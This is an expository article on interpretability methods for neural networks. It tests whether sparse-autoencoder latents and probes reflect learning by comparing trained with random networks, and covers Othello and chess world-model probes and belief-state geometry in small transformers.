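### Larger models and more kinds of randomisation

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made the comparison on models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted autoencoders to the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Besides the ordinary trained model, they used four altered versions:

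- The *step-0* network has the weights that Pythia's developers saved before any training.
- The *fully redrawn* network has random numbers in every weight matrix, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- The *partly redrawn* network is the same, except that it keeps the trained tables that turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into token scores at the end.
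- The *noise control* keeps all the trained weights but replaces the vector for each token with fresh random numbers every time the token occurs, so that "papers" never enters the network the same way twice.

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

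The trained and randomised networks were also closer to each other than either was to the noise control in explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that an autoencoder reproduces. Explained variance measures how well the latents rebuild a vector, not what each latent responds to. A trained and an untrained model could therefore have similar values even if only the trained one has directions for plural nouns, like those Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70m.

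The redrawn networks resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 network did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights as well as their arrangement, and redrawing preserves the trained size. If so, someone who compares a trained network only with its step-0 version may mistake an effect of the size of the weights for an effect of what the network learned.

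### Why random networks preserve structure

A simple case shows how a network can pass structure along without having learned anything. Suppose that a sparse list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero, generates each input vector x through a table of directions D, with some noise ε:

x = Dz + ε

If the first layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, its output is

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The random layer changes the directions from the columns of D to the columns of WD, but leaves z unchanged. The same entries are active on each token, so an autoencoder can look for the same sparse z in the output. If one entry of z stood for the word "papers", there will be a direction for "papers" after the random layer too.

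Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks with two layers. They compared how well autoencoders could rebuild vectors at a given level of sparsity before and after the vectors passed through such a network. Reconstruction at the same sparsity improved after the random network, both for GloVe, a published table of word vectors, and for pure noise with the same mean and variance. Random networks may therefore add apparent sparsity as well as preserve any already in the input. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in full-sized transformers.

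This problem may be worse in language than in other domains, because single words are both rare and meaningful. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork isn't necessarily rare, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

Image models show some of the same effect. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used K-means, a standard clustering method, to group the activations of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They then measured the similarity among the five images that most strongly activated each cluster's direction. The clusters were more coherent than single neurons. This was also true in untrained versions of their models, so a direction can be easier to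 interpret than a neuron even when the network has learned nothing. In the trained network, the clusters' advantage was largest when the researchers judged similarity by average colour and smaller when they judged it by category. This fits the idea that the advantage is partly unlearned, since even random filters pass on a good deal of information about colour.

### Token entropy

Since random networks do best at latents for single words, Heap and colleagues also measured how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. They took the latent's strongest examples, added up its activity on each token t, and divided by the total to get a share pₜ. The entropy of these shares is

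H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

A latent that fires only on the token "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits.

This measure did distinguish the trained networks from the randomised ones. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised networks it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth. For example, a latent from layer 8 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on both "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic bodies. One from layer 12 of the step-0 network fires on "trainers", whether the word refers to staff at a tennis club, medical simulators or running shoes. The automatic description of this second latent begins "Nouns denoting people who train others", so someone who read only the description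 would think the untrained network represents a concept, when it only has a consistent vector for a word.

The trained model stood out because some of its latents had both high entropy and a high description score, meaning that they responded to many different tokens in a way that one description could predict. In the randomised networks, latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse descriptions. High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, because the noise control had the highest entropy, and its latents fire on many tokens that have nothing in common.

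Low entropy does not rule out learning either. In one of the larger dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues made for their one-layer model, more than a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as texts about physics or mathematics. Their token entropy is close to zero, but a feature that picks out "the" only in mathematics requires information from the surrounding words. A latent that fires on every "the" would also have near-zero token entropy, so researchers would have to compare contexts as well as tokens to distinguish the two.

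### How far the two studies disagree

In the appendix to *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues, the shuffled model had a higher median description score than the trained one. Heap and colleagues instead cite the paper as finding that these scores discriminated effectively between random and trained one-layer models. That would fit their own finding that the gap is wider in small models. Human ratings and the predictions about output tokens did favour the trained model, but Heap and colleagues used neither. The two studies use similar description scores, and their results on them mostly agree. In both, single-token latents are easy to describe and raise the average for a random network.

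The trend with size within the Pythia models may be partly due to the width of the autoencoders. Heap and colleagues used 64 latents for each dimension of the residual stream, which gives 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger autoencoder could give every token its own latent. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that latents become more specific as autoencoders grow. However, when they varied the width eightfold on a 160-million-parameter model, the order of the networks stayed the same, so width is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

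The studies also used activations from different parts of the network. Bricken and colleagues used the neurons inside a layer, whose values have passed through a nonlinear function. In the residual stream, each layer adds its output to the token's vector, so a random network can easily preserve the token's identity, even through dozens of layers.

### The autoencoder and its corpus

All of these comparisons hold the autoencoder's text fixed, so they cannot show how much a dictionary depends on that text. The text probably matters a good deal. Bricken and colleagues took activations from 40 million passages of The Pile, the corpus used to train their language model, and found that features became "sharper" as they used more data. Rare properties are hard for an autoencoder to find because they seldom appear in its data. The researchers expect that finding rare features in a large model may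 require running the autoencoder on a substantial fraction of the model's training corpus.

The lack of a latent for some property is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks that property. If someone removed all genetics from the autoencoder's text, the DNA latent would probably disappear, but the language model would predict DNA just as well. To measure how much the latents depend on the kind of text, researchers would have to fit autoencoders to the same network using different kinds. Heap and colleagues varied only the amount. Their results were much the same with a billion tokens as with 100 million, but with only a million, explained variance was far lower and description scores fell sharply in later layers.

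An autoencoder can also produce latents that may have little to do with the network. In the dictionary with the DNA feature, 292 of the 4,096 latents fire on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues found almost no interpretable latents in groups like this one and regard these rare latents as an artefact of how the autoencoder trains. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the work on a different one-layer model and described his results in a comment published with their paper. More than half the latents in his dictionary were very rare, and nearly all of these responded to the same direction in the activations. That direction reappeared when he started the autoencoder from different random weights, so he concluded that it was something real in the model, though he could not interpret it.

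Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the autoencoder's contribution more directly by randomising part of the autoencoder instead of the network. An autoencoder's encoder sets when each latent fires, and its decoder contains the latents' directions. They fitted ordinary autoencoders to Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In the second, the "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

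The restricted autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones on the main tests. The interpretability test measures how accurately a language model can tell from a latent's description which passages activate it, and the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 against 0.90 for ordinary ones. The probing test takes the single latent most closely related to a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and measures how well a classifier can predict the concept from it. Here the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. The causal editing test measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city without altering others, and the scores were 0.73 and 0.72.

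No one restricted version achieved all of these scores, however. The following figures are for one common type of autoencoder at layer 12.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which did much worse at editing, and the headline editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing. Across two models and three layers, ordinary autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three runs, so there may be real differences in the remaining comparisons too. Korznikov and colleagues' word "match" is therefore too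 strong, but the gaps are much smaller than one would hope if these scores measured how well an autoencoder had found the network's features.

They also argue that the soft-frozen decoder could hardly have found those features. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with a given feature is at most about e^(−2304 × 0.8² / 2), or 10⁻³²⁰. Even with 73,728 latents, there is practically no chance that any of them starts that close. But a latent can be useful at a much lower similarity. Let r be its random starting direction and f a feature perpendicular to r, both of length 1. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r, which satisfies the restriction, and 0.6 with f, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder could therefore still learn a great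 deal, and its encoder had no restriction at all.

The free encoder also helps to explain the high interpretability scores. Those scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder controls, so a random decoder need not lower them much. When the encoder was random, only about 30 per cent of the latents scored above 0.7. Even some of these latents seemed to respond to a coherent theme, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns for random directions in BERT. Probing has a different weakness, which is that the best of tens of thousands of latents will often correlate with a concept by chance.

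These results make a good score weaker evidence that the autoencoder has found the network's own units. In a separate experiment on artificial data, most of the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tried reconstructed the activations well but missed most of the true features. The frozen baselines provide much less evidence about whether the network acquired a property, because the network was fully trained in every case. Even a random direction in a trained network can pick up something the network learned.

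### The dead salmon test

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity apparently predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. It uses "dead salmon" to mean a system that is known to contain no relevant mechanism but for which an analysis still returns an explanation. Some cases are as easy to fix as the original. For example, a few components of the activations in a random version of BERT correlate with whether a film review is positive, but so weakly that correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. In harder cases, the effect is far larger than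 chance but no larger than in a random network.

For these, the paper proposes a significance test. The researcher chooses a measure, such as the accuracy of a classifier, and computes it for the trained network. The researcher then creates B random networks, repeats the entire analysis on each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 99 random networks, of which four score at least as high as the trained one, p = 5/100 = 0.05. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps p above zero and the rate of false positives at or below the chosen threshold, however many networks are used. The smallest possible p depends on the number of networks. It is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 networks, and 0.5 with a single shuffled network, as in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The differences Bricken and colleagues saw may well be real, but we cannot tell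 from one network how much shuffled networks differ from one another.

To apply the test to the DNA feature, a researcher would have to repeat the search as well as the measurement in each random network. The feature was picked from 4,096 latents because it matched a property of interest, so it should be compared with the latent in each random network that best matches the same DNA proxy. Almost any good feature would beat a latent chosen at random. Testing every latent separately would repeat the problem in the salmon study, since about 205 of the 4,096 would pass at the 0.05 level even if the network had learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor for each autoencoder, so the full test with 99 of them would take about 50 days of processor time.

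Classifiers with labels are much cheaper to fit, and the paper uses them for its own three tests, each with 100 random networks:

- *Sentiment.* Classifiers that read BERT's average activations predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing at every layer. At no layer were they significantly better than classifiers for random versions of BERT, though the trained model's advantage grew in later layers.
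- *Parts of speech.* Only the middle layers of BERT were significantly better than the random networks at showing whether a word was, for example, a noun or a verb.
- *Geography.* Here the random networks kept the trained token vectors of Pythia-160m and had random layers above them. The token vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the latitude and longitude of named places. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end. The trained layers did somewhat better, and by the last ones the difference was clearly significant.

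BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the first result. Words such as "awful" enter even a random network as distinctive vectors, and a classifier can learn from its labels which of them are negative. The same is true of many parts of speech. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the other layers do not lack this information, since much of it is already in the token vectors and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures how much the trained network adds, and it can miss an addition when random networks already do well on the chosen measure. The paper calls beating random networks a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of the same network might all meet it.

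### Choosing a comparison

The result of a comparison applies only to what the comparison varies. In the geography test, the random networks kept the trained token vectors, so the result can't show whether those vectors acquired their geographical information through training. They very probably did, since a random table would place "Lyon" near "Marseille" only by chance.

| Comparison | What it keeps | What a difference from the real case indicates |
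|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Architecture and text | Training changed the result, by altering either the size or the arrangement of the weights |
| Shuffled weights, or redrawn weights of matching size | Also the typical size of the weights | The arrangement of the weights matters |
| Random layers above trained token vectors | Also what the token vectors learned | The later layers add something |
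| Partly trained network | Everything learned up to that point | Later training adds something |
| Fresh noise for each token | The trained weights | The result depends on tokens having consistent vectors |
| Shuffled labels | The activations | The activations carry the property |
| Random rotation of the activations | Everything that a linear classifier could read | The result depends on particular neurons |
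| Frozen autoencoder parts | The trained network | The autoencoder's own learning matters |

Only the first four concern what the network learned. Shuffled labels test whether a property can be read from the activations. Control tasks give a classifier arbitrary labels to memorise, to check how much of its accuracy comes from the classifier itself rather than the activations. The noise control is useful mainly for confirming that a score can be low. If it had also scored well in the study by Heap and colleagues, the score would have been useless.

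### How much a passed test is worth

The value of a test depends on how often features that reflect no learning pass it. Suppose that a researcher thinks a candidate feature is as likely as not to be learned, and that 90 per cent of learned features and 80 per cent of unlearned ones pass a certain test. (These figures are invented.) If the candidate passes, the probability that it is learned becomes

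0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 53 per cent

which is hardly more than before. Now suppose that only 60 per cent of learned features pass a second test, but only 2 per cent of unlearned ones do. A pass on this test alone gives

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.02) ≈ 97 per cent

The second test is far more informative, although it misses many more learned features. The likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate for learned features divided by the pass rate for unlearned ones, is about 1.1 for the first test and 30 for the second. If only one candidate in ten were learned, a pass would raise the probability that a feature was learned to 11 per cent on the first test and 77 per cent on the second. If half the candidates were learned, failing the second test would still leave a 29 per cent probability that a feature was learned.

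Random networks give an estimate of how often unlearned features would pass a test. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that, at least in large models, features from random networks get high description scores at a rate close to the rate for trained networks. Finding a similar feature in a second trained model may also be weaker evidence of learning than it seems. Two random networks that read the same text could both have a latent for the word "file", and the activity of these latents would be almost perfectly correlated.

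The evidence that the DNA feature was learned is stronger. A latent that fires only on AGT could come from any network, but this one fires on many nucleotide tokens and on the characters that introduce a sequence, and it makes further nucleotides more likely. In the shuffled model, the latents that Bricken and colleagues could interpret responded to single tokens, and the latents' effects on the output were no more predictable than chance. One shuffled network is not enough to estimate how often an unlearned feature would have all these traits, but the rate is probably much closer to 2 per cent than to 80.

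## Experiments in which the rules behind the data are known

Nobody has a complete list of the properties of The Pile, so a researcher who wants to test a feature for DNA or base64 has to write an approximate rule and then examine the cases where the feature and the rule don't match. With artificial data, the researcher writes the program that generates the training sequences and can read its hidden state at every step. The hidden state gives exact labels, even for properties that aren't explicit in the sequences.

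Such properties are also a harder test for an untrained network than sentiment, which can largely be inferred from single words. The position in a board game depends on the whole list of moves and on rules that the list doesn't state, so a network that only passes its input along should not make the position easy to read.

### Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each disc a player places must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. One move can therefore change squares far from where the disc is placed, and a disc can change colour many times.

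In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in Othello games. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and its training data contain no board, colours or rules. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on roughly 110,000 championship games. The first copy's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, against 5.17 per cent for the championship copy and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, they trained another copy on data that excluded every game opening with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

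They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes got wrong, as a range over the eight layers.

| Probe | Random weights | Trained on championship games | Trained on random legal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9 | 23.6–24.3 | 20.4–23.1 |
| Nonlinear (two layers) | 25.4–26.4 | 9.4–12.8 | 1.7–11.3 |

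Training seems to have made little difference to the accuracy of linear probes. Always answering "empty" would be wrong on 47 per cent of squares, so the random network's activations do contain some information about the board, but it is mostly about which squares hold a disc. That is easy to get from the list of moves, because a square stays filled once someone has played there. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on about 23.5 per cent of squares, which is close to all the figures in the first row.

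With nonlinear probes, the lowest error is 1.7 per cent for a trained network and 25.4 per cent for the random one. Although a two-layer probe could in principle compute the board itself, the same kind of probe failed to do so on the random network. This is much stronger evidence of learning from training than most of the comparisons with random networks described so far.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the board state to predict moves. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both missing and wrongly included moves, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

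The same editing method showed that the choice of training games matters. In the network trained on random legal games, a predicted move depended mainly on the squares that made it legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play. But the two sets of games differ greatly in size as well as in strategy, so the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

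### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The linear probes failed because of how the discs were labelled. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent when the labels were black and white.

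A small calculation explains the gap. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it does not, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. Suppose the activations contain one direction for m and another for t. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of m and t, and if all four combinations of their values are equally common, no such sum predicts m × t better than chance. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t. A linear probe therefore could not read the black-and-white labels from this network, even though the labels were correct.

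Nanda and colleagues could also edit the model's representation of the board by adding the "mine" direction for a square. The model then made predictions as if an opponent's disc on that square were the player's own, with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They also found directions that mark which discs the last move flipped, and subtracting one of these cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

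Their own baseline is probably too low to represent what a random network carries. They report that probes on a random network were about 35 per cent accurate, but always answering "empty" would score about 53 per cent, and Li and colleagues' error rates imply over 70 per cent for a random network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a stricter comparison that needs no random network. It scores a probe between a floor, which is how well a chosen set of simple facts about the input predicts the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input predicts it. Garg applies this to four well-known claims about what language models represent, including one about the Othello board, with a floor computed from the input text alone. Some of the claims hold up, but for others the text itself largely explains the probe's score.

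Even 64 accurate linear probes miss some of the structure, because they treat "mine on A4" and "mine on B4" as unrelated. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) therefore use probes that treat squares and colours as separate concepts.

### More models and the question of what they share

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, T5 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random legal games, each model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent.

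Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map to align one model's activations with another's on the same games. For the random legal games, the average cosine similarity after mapping was between 0.73 and 0.97. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes gave. That seems too generous, because the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves 27 to 38 per cent of the time. The similarity could have come from simpler features, such as how many moves had been played or which squares were full. The comparison also included no untrained models, and two networks with random weights may align quite well too when given the same games.

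Ordinary training adjusts the activations at each move to improve both the prediction made there and later predictions that draw on them. "Myopic" training adjusts them only for the prediction made there. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that Othello networks trained myopically represented the board much less well than ordinarily trained ones. They also trained less stably and never predicted moves as accurately, so worse training overall may partly explain the weaker board representation. Still, the result suggests that networks learn to represent the board partly because it helps them predict later moves.

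### Local patterns instead of one rule

A network can have an accurate board in its activations without having learned the rules as a person would state them. A person updates the board after each move, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot feed a finished board back in at the start of the next move. Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete correct board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal, so cruder methods may be enough to find the legal moves. Editing the board still changed the predictions in these positions, so the network seems to use the board alongside a simpler method.

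Later work suggests that much of the computation consists of separate local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from an earlier study that roughly follows one such rule. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It does not do this for the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and the rule is sometimes wrong, so other neurons have to correct it.

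To see how common such neurons are, Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, using the true board, the last move and the flipped squares to predict its activity. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons whose trees matched one pattern that makes a given move legal. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 29 per cent of cases when that pattern made the move legal, and in 9 per cent when a different pattern did. The neurons do some of what their trees describe, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network also uses mechanisms they have not found, and they cite work by Maar on circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next without following local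 rules of this kind.

The network may therefore have learned which moves are legal without having any one feature for the flanking rule. A search for a single direction that represents "this move traps a line of discs", wherever the line is, could fail even though the network almost always follows the rule.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules differently, by feeding the network illegal moves. They divided violations into playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping anything, and playing a move that only the opponent could legally make. Linear probes on the activations after layer 5 could distinguish legal from illegal moves and the kinds of violation from one another. The network assigned illegal moves up to 7.1 per cent of its total probability late in the game. This is compatible with the 0.01 per cent found by Li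 and colleagues because they counted only the top prediction.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labels. It measures the distance between the activation vectors for consecutive moves, ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖, and compares it with the usual distance at the same point in legal games. A move scores high if the distances from that move onwards are unusually short compared with those before it. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector scored the illegal one higher about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did better on moves that trapped nothing (76 per cent) than on moves to occupied squares (60 per cent). Using the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations raised the overall figure to 75 per cent for the best of eight designs. The scores for legal and illegal moves overlap heavily. The main results include no untrained network,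 so they are better evidence of what information the activations contain than of what training added.

Probes can read the board from a network's activations even when the network has learned the game poorly. Nonlinear probes read more than 90 per cent of the squares from the championship network's activations. But Cao and colleagues cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues that this network may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones makes most of its games invalid.

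### Autoencoders for chess and Othello

With board games, researchers can also check what a sparse autoencoder finds against a full list of candidate properties. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on the Othello network and as many on a chess network of the same design. The chess network had learned from 16 million human games in standard notation and predicted a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time. The list for chess has 768 properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, such as "there is a white knight on f3", and the list for Othello has 128.

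*Coverage* measures how well single latents match single properties. For each property, the researchers find the latent that detects it with the highest F1 score, counting a latent as "on" when its activation is above a chosen threshold. Coverage is the average of these highest scores over all the properties.

*Board reconstruction* can use several latents to detect one property. For each property, the researchers use 1,000 games to find every latent that identifies it with at least 95 per cent precision. On another 1,000 games, they predict that the property is present whenever any of those latents is on, and compute the F1 score of the resulting board.

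Suppose four latents respond only to a white knight on f3, each in a different quarter of the positions that have one. Each latent has perfect specificity but a sensitivity of only 25 per cent, so its F1 score is 0.4, and the property contributes 0.4 to coverage. The reconstruction is still perfect, because together the four find every such knight. The best results for each method were as follows.

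| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The reconstruction scores separate the trained and random networks almost completely, unlike the description scores in Heap and colleagues' study of language models. A latent that responds to one word can get a high description score, but the board can't be reconstructed from any single move. Coverage is harder to interpret. Each colour occupies nearly a quarter of the squares in an average Othello position, so a latent that was always on would have an F1 score of roughly 0.38. The random network's coverage of 0.27 is therefore not evidence that its latents track the discs, and the trained network's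 0.52 is only about 0.14 higher than an always-on latent would score.

The trained network's latents also have much lower coverage than the linear probes. The probes show that the network represents the information linearly, so the autoencoders must have split it up or missed it. In an earlier report, also from 2024, Huben and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found only 9 of 180 board-state features in the Othello network. Without the probes, someone might have concluded from that result that the network had learned very little about the board.

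### Belief states

A list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, but in most prediction problems past observations don't fully determine the hidden state. The best a predictor can do is assign a probability to each possible state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a theory of optimal prediction to calculate what those probabilities should be after every possible sequence, then looked for them in a network's activations.

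Their data come from hidden Markov models. Such a model has a few hidden states, moves between them at random, and emits a token at each step. The *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and the next token is x, the new belief is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x. The bold **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x. Dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

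In the Mess3 process there are three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. With the values that Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give for Shai and colleagues' network, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The state it arrives in then emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075. Before any tokens, each state has a probability of 1/3. If the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B comes next, the update goes like this:

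| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After a possible change of state | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by the chance of emitting B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Divided by the total, 0.163 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

State 2 is now the most likely, but State 1 is still a serious possibility because the process rarely changes state. If the same tokens had come in the opposite order, the first two probabilities would be swapped. Each belief is a point in a triangle in which each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

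Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences without giving it any information about the hidden states. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the correct beliefs from its 64-dimensional activations. The plotted predictions closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression can fit data to many shapes, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually as the error fell. A regression fitted to only 20 per cent of the sequences predicted the beliefs for the other 80 per cent about as well. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, which left the target fractal unchanged, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The match therefore depends on pairing each sequence with its correct belief, and it developed through training.

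However, Mess3 is a weak test of one part of the theory. With the values above, the probability that the next token is A is 0.114 + 0.659 b₁, where b₁ is the belief in State 1, and the same formula links the other tokens to the other states. The next-token probabilities therefore form a smaller, shifted copy of the same fractal. A network that predicts well must represent those probabilities in some form near its output, so finding the fractal there does not show that the network represents anything more than next-token probabilities.

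Shai and colleagues' second process makes it possible to tell whether a network represents beliefs or only next-token predictions. The process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. An observer who does not know where in the cycle a sequence starts can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit but different ones for later bits. Distances between beliefs in the network's representation closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). So the network keeps information that it does not need until later. Shai and colleagues found this geometry only in the activations of all layers taken together, whereas the geometry for Mess3 was clear in the final layer alone.

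A sequential update such as the one in the table is awkward for a transformer, which processes all positions in parallel. Cao and colleagues summarise *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) as proposing that the attention layers handle such updates by adding up small corrections from each earlier token.

Another follow-up, by Emneby and colleagues, complicates the original result. It tested whether the same network uses the directions that Shai and colleagues' regression found, which the original study did not test. Emneby and colleagues moved the activations so that the regression would decode a new belief, then compared the network's predictions with those the new belief implies.

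| Directions | Error in reading the belief | Error in predictions after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Directions trained on the edits themselves | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression reads the belief best, but edits along its directions hardly change the output. Its directions are almost perpendicular to those that work, at 89.8 degrees, and the activations barely vary along them. The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each main axis of variation in the activations, the weight is

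w = covariance with the belief / (variance along the axis + λ/n)

where n is the number of data points and λ is zero for ordinary regression. An axis with a tiny variance can get an enormous weight even if its covariance with the belief is slight. Ridge regression uses a positive λ, which prevents this. The network does carry and use the belief, so the main claim survives, but the plane where the fractal looks sharpest is not the one that drives its predictions.

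These processes have at most five hidden states and three tokens. Shai and colleagues note that natural language would have far more possible states than a network has dimensions, so any belief states in a large model must take a compressed form that the theory does not yet predict. They also point out that someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the absence of this geometry would not show that a network had failed to learn the process.

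### Recovering planted features

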